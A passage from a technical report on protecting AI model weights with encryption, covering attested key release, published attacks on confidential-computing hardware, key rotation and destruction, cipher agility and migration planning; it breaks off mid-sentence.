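The key service has to give the data key to genuine servers and nobody else. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft, set out a working example that runs an encrypted model on sample health data in a rented cloud machine. It uses Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others) from the cloud operator's software. The release follows the same outline as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, but divides the key service's work among three parts:

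1. The processor measures the virtual machine's starting state by hashing its firmware, boot loader, operating system and application code. It signs the hashes and a platform identifier with an attestation key rooted in the hardware.
2. Intel's attestation service checks this report and issues a token that includes the measurements and the virtual machine's fresh RSA public key.
3. The virtual machine sends the token to a key broker, which compares the measurements with its own reference values. If they match, the broker asks the key manager for the model's key.
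4. The key manager applies a separate policy before it hands over the key.
5. The broker encrypts the model's key with a fresh AES key, encrypts that AES key with the virtual machine's public key, and sends both.

The plaintext key therefore exists in the key manager, briefly in the broker, and then in the virtual machine's protected memory. An intruder in the broker could collect every key that passes through. A safer design would have an HSM encrypt the key directly for the virtual machine, so that the broker handled only ciphertext. The exchange also uses RSA, so an attacker who recorded it could decrypt it with a future quantum computer.

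The example uses shortcuts that would be dangerous in production. The broker's settings file contains an administrator password, which Bartock and colleagues tell operators of real systems to delete after setup. The example also does not verify the broker's TLS certificate.

Attestation covers the code as it was at launch. If the approved program has a bug, an attacker can exploit it after the key arrives, and the attestation report from launch will still look valid. Bartock and colleagues limit their claims to "normal operation" on a patched platform.

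A genuine attestation report also doesn't prove that the chip belongs to the developer. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of connections that combine TLS with attestation, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection. With all seven, an attacker could get a client to verify an honest server and then encrypt its data for a compromised one. The affected systems include one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

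A key service should therefore also compare the platform identifier with a list of the developer's own machines. This wouldn't stop every diversion, but an attacker would have to compromise a machine on the list.

### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

In the usual design, the CPU decrypts the weights before sending them to the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to receive the weights still encrypted. The accelerator would block the host machine's access to accelerator memory before decrypting anything, and would encrypt all outgoing data before restoring that access. A compromised CPU could then read only ciphertext.

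NVIDIA's hardware meets some of these demands. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a system in which the CPU and GPU agree on a session key and exchange encrypted data through a shared area of memory. The table compares the draft with that description, Thiergart and colleagues' own assessment of Blackwell, and NVIDIA's newer hardware.

| SL5 draft | NVIDIA hardware |
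|---|---|
| A key store that the host can't read | Key slots closed to the host's virtual-machine software |
| Memory isolation under the accelerator's control | Depends on the CPU's protected environment |
| Decryption of stored weights only in the accelerator | The CPU normally decrypts them first |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | None between Hopper GPUs, up to 8 GPUs on Blackwell, 72 on Vera Rubin |
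| Only signed code on the accelerator, including the programs that run the model | Signed firmware, but further code checks depend on the CPU |
| Physical protection wherever plaintext exists | Sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope |

Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. That closes one gap for large models that need more than eight GPUs, but the protected area still includes the CPUs. Slower inference is becoming less of an obstacle. NVIDIA claims that inference on Blackwell keeps up to 98 per cent of its normal speed, but this is a best case, and Jain and colleagues' estimate implies a larger delay.

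Signed code isn't enough either, because an attacker who controls the host might combine approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that firmware could check the order of operations, or that developers could merge the operations into larger programs and verify those. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which firmware checks the order and the CPU doesn't need to be trusted.

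Outsiders can't easily verify what the chips do. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together how the system works from scattered documents and experiments, because NVIDIA had published the source code of only one component. Its account of some other parts is informed speculation. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, for example by checking that the host can't read the accelerators' memory. They list as an open question whether suitable chips will arrive in time, since new hardware features take years to develop.

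### Attacks on the protected hardware

Attested release depends on the guarantees that outsiders can't read protected memory and that nobody can forge an attestation report. Researchers broke both several times in 2025 and 2026.

| Attack | Published | Access needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access, with a device costing under $1,000 | Secrecy of keys in memory, including attestation keys |
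| Extraction of AMD's root secret | May 2026 | Software only | Secrecy of the seed behind the attestation key on an older chip |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the server's software and brief physical access, with a device costing under $200 | Assurance that memory is up to date, and attestation on Intel |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the cloud operator's software | Memory protection and attestation on AMD |

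In the TEE.fail attack, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech put a device between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*). From this traffic they worked out secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker with an attestation key can run an unprotected server and sign a report describing it as approved and protected. The same method defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the CPU's virtual machine.

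If the key service accepts any genuine chip, an attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key at leisure and use it to forge a report requesting the weights' data key, all without access to the developer's data centre. A list of approved machines would stop this, because the forged report would contain the identity of a chip that isn't on the list.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board that silently discards some of the processor's writes to memory. The old data remains there and still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel's system, they used this to take control of protected virtual machines and forge attestation reports. The effect on AMD was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which adds that no simple software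 patch can fix the problem.

Intel and AMD responded to both attacks by saying that physical access is outside the threats their products are meant to stop. Nertney and Mandakolathur also exclude sophisticated physical attacks, but they list protection against devices attached to memory buses among NVIDIA's goals. NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect the CPU's memory, and they don't promise protection against such devices.

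The software attacks are more worrying for a developer who rents servers, because an intruder could carry them out remotely. *Mior* (2026) changed how an AMD system routes data inside the machine, so that the security processor appeared to set up memory protection but left part of it undone. Malicious software belonging to the cloud operator could then read the virtual machine's memory or forge its reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the secret seed from which AMD's Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Someone who has the seed can claim to be running the latest firmware, and a later update can't change the seed because it is built into the chip.

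Attestation is still useful because an attacker needs physical access or deep control of a server to defeat it, which is much harder to get than a stolen password. But a valid attestation report shouldn't be enough to release a key. The server should also be on a list of known machines, be in a guarded building and have limits on the data it can send out. Intel plans stronger attestation and post-quantum cryptography for TDX but has given no dates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

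### Rotating and retiring keys

Rotating a wrapping key means creating a new version and using it for all new data keys. Key services usually keep the old version to open older data keys. Rotation therefore limits how many files each version covers, but it doesn't protect a file that a thief has already copied along with its wrapped key, because the old version can still open that key.

To protect the stolen copy, the developer must rewrap its own data keys under the new version of the wrapping key and destroy the old version. After that, no key can open the thief's wrapped copy. However, the data key itself hasn't changed, so the thief could still succeed by stealing it from a server or by getting both the newly wrapped copy and the new wrapping key. To prevent this, the developer must re-encrypt the weights under a new data key and destroy the old data key.

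Rotating keys doesn't remove an intruder who is still inside the system, because an intruder with a hijacked account can use the new key as easily as the old one. Rotation makes most sense after a suspected theft or when someone with access to the keys leaves, provided the developer also closes the account involved. Rotating on a fixed schedule is less useful, although it gives staff practice and reveals systems that fail when a key changes.

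When a model is retired, its developer may forget to revoke the permissions to use its keys. A thief could then use an old service account to unwrap the data key years later. The developer should remove those permissions on the day of retirement and move the model's wrapping key to an HSM with no network connection. If some users can still access the model after retirement, as with Claude Opus 3, its key has to stay online, and the model needs the same controls as any other in service.

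### Erasing files by destroying their keys

Deleting 52 TB of checkpoints from every server and backup is slow, and it is easy to miss a copy. If the developer destroys the only key that opens them, all the copies become unreadable at once, including stolen ones.

Destroying a key erases the weights only if the developer destroys every copy of it, including any in HSM backups or the memory of running servers. A data key that exists only in wrapped form becomes useless once its wrapping key is gone, but a single plaintext copy in an old log would still allow someone to decrypt the weights. If a root key is split so that any three of five shares recover it, destroying three shares is enough, because the remaining two reveal nothing about the key. GPU session keys are easier to deal with, since NVIDIA's hardware destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, according to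 Nertney and Mandakolathur.

Even after the key is destroyed, the ciphertext stays unreadable only as long as the cipher remains unbroken. If the destroyed key was an AES-256 key, a thief would have 2^256 possible keys to search. Destroying an RSA private key gives much weaker protection, because a quantum computer could recompute the key from the public key and reverse the erasure.

Suppose a hospital asks a company to delete a model fine-tuned on its patients' notes. The company should destroy the key and delete every copy of the encrypted weights it can find, since a future weakness in AES can't expose ciphertext that no longer exists.

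A saboteur could also destroy an archive by deleting its 32-byte key. Cloud key services commonly wait days or weeks before permanently deleting a key, which gives staff time to notice a malicious request. An archive's owner should also require two people to approve the deletion.

### What developers say about their own keys

Leading developers have described parts of their security in public. When Anthropic introduced stricter protection for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outbound bandwidth. The key-release design it published with Pattern Labs was only a reference design. In 2024 OpenAI proposed that the industry develop accelerators that keep weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, with keys tied to particular GPUs. The proposal did not describe OpenAI's own servers.

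Security staff at both companies also contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but note that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

An outsider can't learn from these statements whether the servers that answer public requests must pass attestation before they get a key, how many files one key opens, how many people it takes to recover a root key, or whether the cloud provider could use the keys without the developer's approval. Developers have good reason not to disclose who the custodians are or where they store their shares. But they could safely publish the number of shares needed and the rules for releasing a key, because a sound system shouldn't depend on keeping those secret.

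## Designing storage so that a cipher can be replaced

Careful key management can't protect an archive if somebody finds a serious weakness in its cipher. The developer then has to re-encrypt every file with a different cipher, and the time this takes depends on how its engineers built the storage system years earlier.

The NIST white paper *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines cryptographic agility as "the capabilities needed to replace and adapt cryptographic algorithms" while keeping systems secure and running. The version updated on 29 June 2026 keeps this definition.

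Past replacements were slow. NIST standardised AES in 2001 but didn't disallow Triple DES, an older stopgap, until 2024. Researchers found a weakness in the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST's deadline for abandoning it completely is the end of 2030. Barker and colleagues attribute much of the delay to designers who expected an algorithm to last as long as the system around it. If a developer took 23 years to replace the cipher on an archive that must stay secret for 20, X + Y in Mosca's inequality would be 43 years. A developer should be able to move much faster than a whole industry, because it controls the programs that write and read its weight files.

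NIST (2025) calls its white paper a starting point for mechanisms suited to particular environments, and much of the paper's detail concerns network connections. Two machines on a network can agree on a cipher that both support, but a program that writes a file cannot negotiate with the program that reads it, which may run 20 years later.

### Labelling each file with its cipher

The reader therefore needs a label that identifies the algorithm. Some protocols include an explicit algorithm identifier, while others imply the algorithm through their version number. Barker and colleagues prefer explicit identifiers because without them every new cipher requires a new protocol version. One identifier normally covers the cipher, key length and mode together, so that nobody can combine them wrongly.

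A header for a weight file might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 2 | How to read the other fields |
| Suite | W1 | File cipher, wrapping scheme and signature scheme |
| Wrapping key | Archive key, version 3 | Which key the key service should use |
| Wrapped data key | About 40 bytes | The key to the file, in encrypted form |
| Chunk size | 1 MiB | Where each nonce and tag applies |
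| Model and version | Checkpoint 41 | Protection against swapped files |
| Signature | Depends on the suite | Protection of all the fields above |

A suite is a fixed set of algorithms with one name. If each algorithm were named separately, three file ciphers, three wrapping schemes and two signature schemes would give 18 combinations, and a loader might have to handle one that nobody had tested. Barker and colleagues note that the number of suites also grows if designers name every useful combination. A developer that controls the software that writes the files and the software that reads them can avoid this by defining only two or three suites.

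The fields also need to accommodate longer values. An Ed25519 signature, the elliptic-curve type in Zhu and colleagues' format, takes 64 bytes, whereas a signature from the smallest version of the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA takes 2,420. Software that reserves exactly 64 bytes would have to change before it could read the longer signature.

The loader has to read the header before it can verify it, so it should check the signature before acting on anything else. The developer can add a second safeguard by deriving the key that encrypts the file from both the data key and the label:

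K_file = KDF(data key ‖ suite ‖ model and version)

The loader uses the suite name to derive the key, so if an attacker changes the name, the loader derives a different key and every authentication tag fails to verify. Using the name in this way also prevents two ciphers from sharing a key by accident.

### Keeping the choice of cipher out of the code

If hundreds of programs call AES by name, engineers must find and edit all of them to replace it. A cryptographic programming interface avoids this by giving programs general commands, such as "encrypt this file for the archive", and leaving the choice of algorithm to a library. Barker and colleagues give the example of AES-GCM and AES-CCM, two authenticated encryption modes that can share nearly identical commands, so engineers can switch between them by changing the library's settings.

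Administrators should keep the list of allowed algorithms separate from both the programs and the library. Under such a policy, an attempt to encrypt with Triple DES might fail while decryption still works, so that staff can open old files. A developer could give each suite for weight files one of three statuses:

| Status | Writing new files | Reading old files |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Allowed | Allowed |
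| Read-only | Refused | Allowed |
| Withdrawn | Refused | Refused, except for the migration job |

The key service is a good place to enforce a ban on a cipher, because every inference server must get its data keys from it. One change there affects all servers at once, including any with outdated settings. But a training cluster that generates its own data keys could still write files with a forbidden cipher. The cluster should get its data keys from the service too, and a scanner should check the headers of new files.

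Loaders must support reading the new format before any program starts writing it, or servers will fail when they restart. Loaders must also keep supporting the old format until no files in that format remain.

Read-only status protects old files against only some cipher weaknesses. If an attack lets somebody forge the old cipher's tags, a server could load altered weights without detecting the change. The developer can guard against this by recording a hash of each encrypted file in a separate place while the cipher is still sound, then checking the file against that hash before loading it.

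Some old software has its cipher built in so deeply that nobody can safely change it. Barker and colleagues suggest placing a gateway in front of it to apply modern encryption. For example, a developer with an outdated backup system could encrypt weight files before the system receives them.

Thiergart and colleagues say little about which algorithms belong on the allowed list. Their SL5 draft requires encryptors on links between facilities to be validated to level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for testing cryptographic modules. For most other uses, it defers to the organisation's own policy and to frameworks such as CNSSI 1253, which covers US national security systems and specifies FIPS-validated cryptography wherever components support it. The draft therefore doesn't go out of date when an algorithm does, but a developer could meet the draft's own requirements while wrapping its archive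 keys with RSA.

### Finding everything that needs replacing

A cryptographic inventory lists the algorithms, keys and libraries that protect each asset. Barker and colleagues advise starting with the most valuable data and using automated tools to find the rest. For weights, the inventory should cover every copy of every checkpoint, including backups. It should let staff find all the data keys wrapped with RSA, or the files encrypted by a faulty version of a library.

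Labelled headers make much of this inventory easy to compile, because a scanner can read them without decrypting the weights. They don't show how the keys travelled to the servers, how the HSM encrypts its backups or which cipher protects the disks, so the developer has to record those separately. The developer should also guard the inventory closely, since a thief could use it to find the copies that are easiest to attack.

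In a rented data centre, replacing a cipher depends partly on the cloud provider. Barker and colleagues say providers are responsible for the agility of their HSMs, attestation services and key management. A developer that relies on a cloud key service can't move to a new wrapping algorithm until the provider offers it, and another provider might not offer the same one.

Barker and colleagues also outline four levels of maturity, adapted from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The last column applies them to weight storage.

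| Tier | Organisation | Weight storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Partial | Each team chooses its own cryptography | Research and serving teams use different formats, and nobody has a full list |
| 2, Risk-informed | Managers have approved a policy, but not every team follows it | The inventory covers current models but misses old checkpoints |
| 3, Repeatable | The policy is in force, with automated discovery and regular tests | Scanners find every encrypted file, and staff rehearse a switch |
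| 4, Adaptive | Executives receive regular measurements of agility | Executives know how long a switch would take and what it would cost |

These levels mostly describe management. A company could have excellent policies and still own chips that support only one algorithm. A better guide is probably how long staff took to move a real model to another suite in the last rehearsal. Barker and colleagues likewise recommend measuring the time, cost and ease of migration, and accept that no single maturity model suits every organisation.

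### CryptoTensors as a worked example

CryptoTensors has a separate header, which makes some changes easy, although Zhu and colleagues didn't design the format mainly for replacing ciphers. The table describes the format's main parts.

| Part | What the developer can change | Threat from a quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | The layout of later files | None |
| Key names and addresses | The master key, signing key or key service | None to the addresses themselves |
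| Wrapped data keys | The master key and, with a new label, the wrapping cipher | None if AES-256 wraps them |
| Nonce and tag for each tensor | The tensor's cipher, with a new label | None with AES-256 |
| Access policy | The conditions for releasing the master key | Forged attestation reports, if the policy relies on them |
| Ed25519 signature | The signature scheme and key | Forged headers |
| Link to the key service | The key exchange, outside the file | Theft of the master key from a recorded connection |

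Zhu and colleagues encode the nonces, tags, wrapped keys and signature as variable-length text, so a longer nonce or a post-quantum signature would fit. The person saving the model already chooses the encryption and signature algorithms.

The format's weak point is that the fields Zhu and colleagues list for each tensor include its nonce, tag and wrapped key, but not the name of its cipher. AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, an authenticated cipher common in TLS, both take 32-byte keys and usually have 12-byte nonces and 16-byte tags, so a loader can't determine from these fields which cipher was used. The format's key records follow the JSON Web Key standard, which has an optional algorithm entry, but that entry describes the master key or signing key, not the tensor's cipher. A developer should add a suite name for the tensors, which the header's signature would then protect.

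Replacing the master key of the 32-billion-parameter model requires rewrapping 707 data keys and signing a new header, but leaves the roughly 65 GB of encrypted weights unchanged. If the new header is longer, the software has to move all the weights within the file, so it is worth leaving spare space for the header to grow. For example, wrapping every data key with ML-KEM-1024 would add about 1.5 MB to the header in text form. Changing the tensors' cipher takes much more work because the software must decrypt and rewrite all 65 GB.

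The public-key cryptography on the link to the key service needs replacing before the Ed25519 signatures, because a later update can't protect a connection that somebody has already recorded.

### What hardware fixes in place

Engineers can update a library in days, but they can't change the circuits in a chip after it leaves the factory. Barker and colleagues name one exception, field-programmable gate arrays, which owners can reconfigure.

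| Component | What is fixed | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| AES instructions in a processor | Fast execution of AES only | Run another cipher more slowly in software |
| Disk encryption in the operating system | Often the list of ciphers in the system's core | Install a new version and restart |
| Self-encrypting drive | The cipher in the drive's controller | Encrypt files before they reach the drive |
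| Encrypted links between GPUs | The cipher built into the chips | Usually new chips |
| Check on boot firmware | The public key and signature scheme | Usually none |
| HSM | Its accelerator chips and supported algorithms | A firmware update from the vendor, or a new HSM |

Boot firmware is the hardest case. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and to verify it with keys embedded during manufacture. This stops an intruder from replacing the firmware, but it makes the first choice of signature scheme permanent. If the scheme uses elliptic curves, somebody with a quantum computer could sign firmware that switches off memory isolation and attestation. Barker and colleagues advise choosing the most conservative algorithm for any function that cannot be updated, and making sure it will remain secure for the device's whole life.

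HSMs are easier to update, but the developer depends on the vendor for updates. A developer that buys HSMs in 2026 and plans to use them until 2033 should ask before buying whether the vendor will add new algorithms, whether the device can store their larger keys, and which signature protects the firmware updates. If that signature is RSA, a quantum computer could threaten the update process.

Envelope encryption makes an inflexible HSM less of a problem, because the device handles only short data keys. The developer can re-encrypt terabytes of weights with a new cipher in ordinary software and keep the same HSM, as long as its wrapping algorithm is still secure.

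Accelerators take the longest to change. The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues therefore urge developers to approach chip makers while the hardware is still being designed. That is also the time to request a post-quantum firmware signature.

### Whether agility makes storage less safe

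Supporting several ciphers can expose a system to downgrade attacks, in which an attacker tricks it into using the weakest one. Barker and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever a protocol fails to protect the integrity of the negotiation that selects the cipher.

The loader for Zhu and colleagues' format treats any file without the encryption-key field as an ordinary Safetensors file. An attacker who can replace a stored model could therefore supply unencrypted, unsigned weights, and the loader would accept them without checking a signature. Configuring production servers to reject every file that isn't encrypted and signed under an allowed suite prevents this.

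Other downgrades are harder to notice. An attacker who can edit the encryption policy might switch new checkpoints back to RSA key wrapping. The files would open normally, but a thief could copy them and keep them until a quantum computer can break RSA. An attacker could also restore an old header that the developer had signed before rewrapping the keys. Its signature would still be valid, so the key service must refuse to use the old wrapping key.

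The code for a reserve cipher that has never encrypted a real model may also contain errors that nobody discovers until an emergency. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that optional features make software more complex and often get little testing, and recommend removing options that nobody uses.

WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, avoids the problem by supporting only one set of ciphers. If one of them breaks, everyone has to install a new version. This works well for connections, which end within hours or days. A storage system can't copy this approach completely, because it must be able to read old files while it replaces them.

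It can come close with one suite in use and one in reserve:

| | Suite in use | Reserve suite |
|---|---|---|
| File cipher | AES-256-GCM | ChaCha20-Poly1305 |
| Key wrapping | AES-256 | ChaCha20-Poly1305 |
| Signature | ML-DSA | SLH-DSA |

SLH-DSA is a NIST signature standard based on hash functions, so an attack on lattices wouldn't affect it. Its signatures can reach about 50 KB, which hardly matters in a file of several terabytes. If ML-DSA alone were broken, the developer could define a third suite that kept AES and changed the signature scheme, then sign the files again without re-encrypting the weights.

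The best way to test the reserve suite is to use it regularly. Every few months, staff could encrypt a real checkpoint with it, load the file on a test server and compare the result with the original weights. They should also try to load files with an altered suite name, a missing signature or a withdrawn cipher, and confirm that the server rejects each one. With two suites and regular tests, the extra risk from agility seems small compared with the risk of having no way to replace a broken cipher.

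### Encrypting with two ciphers

A developer can also use both ciphers from the start. It encrypts the plaintext P with the first cipher and then encrypts the result with the second:

C = E₂(K₂, E₁(K₁, P))

If the two keys are independent, the combination is at least as secure as the stronger cipher. The proof starts from an attacker who has a method for breaking the double encryption. "Breaking" means choosing two messages of equal length, receiving the encryption of one, and working out which it is. The same method would then break each cipher alone:

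1. To attack E₁, the attacker takes a ciphertext made with E₁, picks a random K₂ and encrypts it again with E₂. The result is a normal double encryption, so the method identifies the message.
2. To attack E₂, the attacker picks a random K₁ and encrypts both messages with E₁. The attacker submits these two ciphertexts as the messages for E₂, then applies the method to what comes back.

If either cipher resists such attacks, no such method exists. The argument assumes the attacker can pick one key without knowing the other, so it fails if the developer derives K₂ from K₁.

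Under weaker definitions of security, the order of the two ciphers can matter. Ueli Maurer and James Massey showed in 1993 that double encryption in such cases is guaranteed only to be at least as strong as the first cipher, because the second might be weak when encrypting the first one's output. Modern authenticated ciphers are designed to meet the stronger definition, so this is a minor concern for AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305.

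Two 256-bit keys don't give 512 bits of security. A thief who knows some of the plaintext can encrypt it under every possible K₁, decrypt the ciphertext under every possible K₂ and look for a match in the middle. That takes about

2^256 + 2^256 = 2^257

operations, plus an impossible amount of storage. The same shortcut is why Triple DES, with three 56-bit keys, provides only 112 bits. A second layer thus protects against a flaw in one cipher and adds almost nothing against guessing, which AES-256 already makes hopeless.

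ChaCha20 is a good partner for AES because it relies on addition, rotation and XOR, while AES uses a table of substitutions. Rijndael-256, the wider-block cipher that NIST plans to standardise, would be a poor partner because it is so closely related to AES that one discovery might weaken both. ChaCha20 isn't on NIST's list of approved ciphers, so developers bound by federal rules should use it only alongside AES.

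Adding a second layer of encryption would lengthen loading only modestly. On the machine that Zhu and colleagues tested, AES would take about six minutes of the 45 needed to load 2 TB. Processors have no special instructions for ChaCha20, so it might take three times as long as AES. Loading with both ciphers would then take a little over an hour, or less if several machines shared the work. The second set of nonces and tags would barely enlarge the file.

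If the developer wraps both data keys with AES, a thief who breaks AES gets both keys, and the second layer is useless. The developer should instead wrap K₁ with AES and K₂ with ChaCha20, under separate wrapping keys. The keys should also come from separate random number generators and shouldn't travel over connections that a single attack could break.

Opening the file requires both keys, so losing either one makes the archive permanently unreadable. In the earlier example, a root key split so that any three of five shares recover it had a 0.9 per cent chance of being lost over 20 years. With two such keys, the chance of losing at least one would be about 1.8 per cent. Requiring four of nine shares for each key would reduce this to about 0.01 per cent.

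### Two network encryptors from different suppliers

Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar idea to the links between facilities. They require at least two encryptors from different suppliers, connected in series, following the NSA's "Rule of Two". If one device has a firmware flaw or manages its keys badly, an eavesdropper still has to get past the other.

The rule mainly guards against faulty or sabotaged products. The draft doesn't require the two devices to use different algorithms, so both might use AES with keys from the same elliptic curve. An attacker who recorded the traffic and later broke that curve could decrypt both layers. The suppliers might also have built their products on the same open-source library. A developer can get more protection from the rule by setting up one encryptor with ML-KEM and the other with keys that staff deliver by hand.

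Each extra device is another point of failure. If each encryptor is down for nine hours a year and blocks traffic when it fails, two in series could interrupt the link for up to 18 hours a year. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for these devices as an open question. They are also unsure whether even several encryptors can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states.

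### Preparing to switch or layering from the start

Agility helps only with files that the developer still controls. A second layer also protects copies that a thief has already taken.

| Event | One cipher, ready to switch | Two ciphers from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Published break of AES, no files stolen | Safe if the developer re-encrypts in time | Safe while the second cipher holds |
| Published break of AES after a theft | Stolen files exposed | Safe while the second cipher holds |
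| Secret break of AES | Exposed, because nobody knows to switch | Safe while the second cipher holds |
| Serious bug in one encryption library | Files stolen before the repair exposed | Safe if the layers use different libraries |
| Theft of all the keys, or of weights from a running server | Exposed | Exposed |

How much a second layer of encryption helps depends on whether the two ciphers could fail together. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious break within 20 years. If the breaks are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a single discovery that breaks both, such as a new method of attack by AI systems, the combined risk rises to about 1.2 per cent. The second cipher should therefore have as little as possible in common with the first. These percentages are invented for illustration and are probably too high for AES-256.

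For a frontier model in service, one layer of AES-256 and a tested way to replace it are enough, because the weights lose their value quickly. Layering ciphers makes more sense for a model fine-tuned on medical records, or an archived model with rare dangerous abilities. Staff seldom open these files, so slower loading hardly matters, and the files may have to stay secret for longer than anyone can predict a single cipher's strength.

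A layered archive still needs labelled files and a way to switch ciphers, because after one cipher breaks, only the other protects it. The developer can then add a new outer layer by encrypting the existing ciphertext, without unwrapping the data keys or exposing the weights. The same method works for an archive that has only AES today, although copies stolen before the change will still have only one layer.

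## Carrying out a migration

Labelled files and a tested reserve cipher make a migration possible, but staff still have to carry it out on files that may be spread over several buildings and ten years of backups. The migration is also risky because it decrypts many data keys in a short time, may hold plaintext weights in memory, and leaves the old copies alongside the new ones until somebody deletes them.

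### The steps in order

1. Staff list every copy of every checkpoint and every route by which its data key reaches a machine.
2. They rank the files by how easily someone could copy them and how long they must stay secret.
3. They replace the key exchange on connections that carry weights or keys.
4. They rewrap the data keys under a sound wrapping key.
5. They re-encrypt any file whose cipher or data key is in doubt.
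6. They decrypt each new file once and compare it with a hash of the original weights.
7. They disable the old keys, wait, and then destroy them.
8. They delete the old ciphertext, including backups.

A list compiled by hand will have gaps. The Office of Management and Budget's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo to US federal agencies, recommends tools that scan program code and network traffic and collect the results in a "cryptographic bill of materials". The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the executive order behind the memo, gives the US cybersecurity agency CISA until 19 March 2027 to publish the minimum contents of such a bill. A developer could then ask the makers of its HSMs and accelerators to supply one. Scanners won't find a tape in a cupboard, or a checkpoint that a researcher copied to a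 cluster the company no longer rents, so staff also have to go through old invoices and ask people.

The memo tells agencies to give priority to systems with data that will still be sensitive in 2030. Developers can ask the same question about each model, and the answers might produce a queue like this:

| Files | Main exposure | Must stay secret for | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on patients' notes, RSA-wrapped, in a rented bucket | Theft of the file with its wrapped key | 50 years | First |
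| Retired models, RSA-wrapped, on off-site tapes | Theft of a tape | 20 years | Second |
| Frontier model in service, AES-wrapped | Recordings of the data key on its way to servers | 2 years | Connections only |
| Checkpoints that nobody needs | Any of the above | Varies | Delete them |

Deleting files is the easiest form of migration. If 300 of 500 old checkpoints have no further use, deleting them cuts the remaining work by 60 per cent.

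The developer migrates key exchange before the files because the later steps send data keys, and perhaps whole models, across the network. If those connections still relied on elliptic curves, an eavesdropper could record the new keys in transit.

The hash in step 6 detects errors that authentication tags miss. A valid tag on the new file shows only that the file has not changed since the job encrypted it. If the job read the wrong checkpoint, or a memory fault altered some weights before encryption, the tag will still be valid. The training cluster should therefore record a hash of the plaintext when it first saves a checkpoint. For older files without a recorded hash, the job can check the old tags and compute the hash during the first decryption.

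Disabling a key before destroying it lets staff test the inventory. Any server or backup job that still depends on the key will fail, and staff can then re-enable the key. Keeping the key disabled for a month is probably long enough to catch services that restart weekly, but not a backup that staff test once a year.

Destroying the old wrapping key is enough if it was an AES-256 key. If it was an RSA key, staff also have to find and delete the wrapped data keys, because a quantum computer could recompute the RSA key. Many storage services automatically keep earlier versions of each file, so an old header with RSA-wrapped keys can survive long after staff have replaced it.

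### When rewrapping is enough

In Zhu and colleagues' format, each tensor's wrapped key, with the nonce and tag that protect it, takes 84 characters of the header. Rewrapping all 707 keys of the 32-billion-parameter model therefore changes about 59 KB of a 65 GB file, plus the signature. Cloud object storage usually can't edit part of a file in place, so a developer who expects to rewrap often should keep the wrapped keys in a small separate file.

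Rewrapping doesn't protect a copy that an attacker has already taken with its old wrapping. An attacker could also take only the header, whose 178 KB of encryption data would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about 1.5 seconds. If RSA wrapped the data keys, the attacker could recover them with a future quantum computer and then return for the 65 GB of ciphertext. Rewrapping wouldn't prevent this, because it leaves the data keys unchanged. Re-encrypting the weights under new data keys would prevent it, as long as the developer also deleted the old ciphertext.

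| Situation | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| RSA or elliptic-curve wrapping, and no sign that anyone copied the wrapped keys | Rewrap |
| Routine change of wrapping key | Rewrap |
| Someone may have copied the wrapped keys but not the weights, and the wrapping is weak | Re-encrypt under new data keys |
| The wrapping key leaked | Re-encrypt, unless the wrapped keys certainly stayed private |
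| A data key leaked, or a faulty generator produced it | Re-encrypt under new data keys |
| A nonce repeated | Re-encrypt under new data keys |
| AES itself is in doubt | Re-encrypt with another cipher, or add a layer |
| Someone copied the file and its wrapped key | Nothing protects that copy |

Re-encrypting every model exposes the weights, because it puts their plaintext into a worker's memory, where an intruder could collect the whole archive. Rewrapping the data keys avoids this risk because it can take place inside an HSM. A developer with sound data keys and AES-256 files should not re-encrypt the weights. If re-encryption is necessary, the workers should run inside an enclave on an isolated network with a cap on outbound data.

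### A petabyte of checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 500 checkpoints of 2 TB each, a petabyte in total, and needs to re-encrypt all of them. The times that Zhu and colleagues measured for a single tensor work out at 5.7 GB per second for decryption and 6.9 for encryption. At those speeds one worker needs

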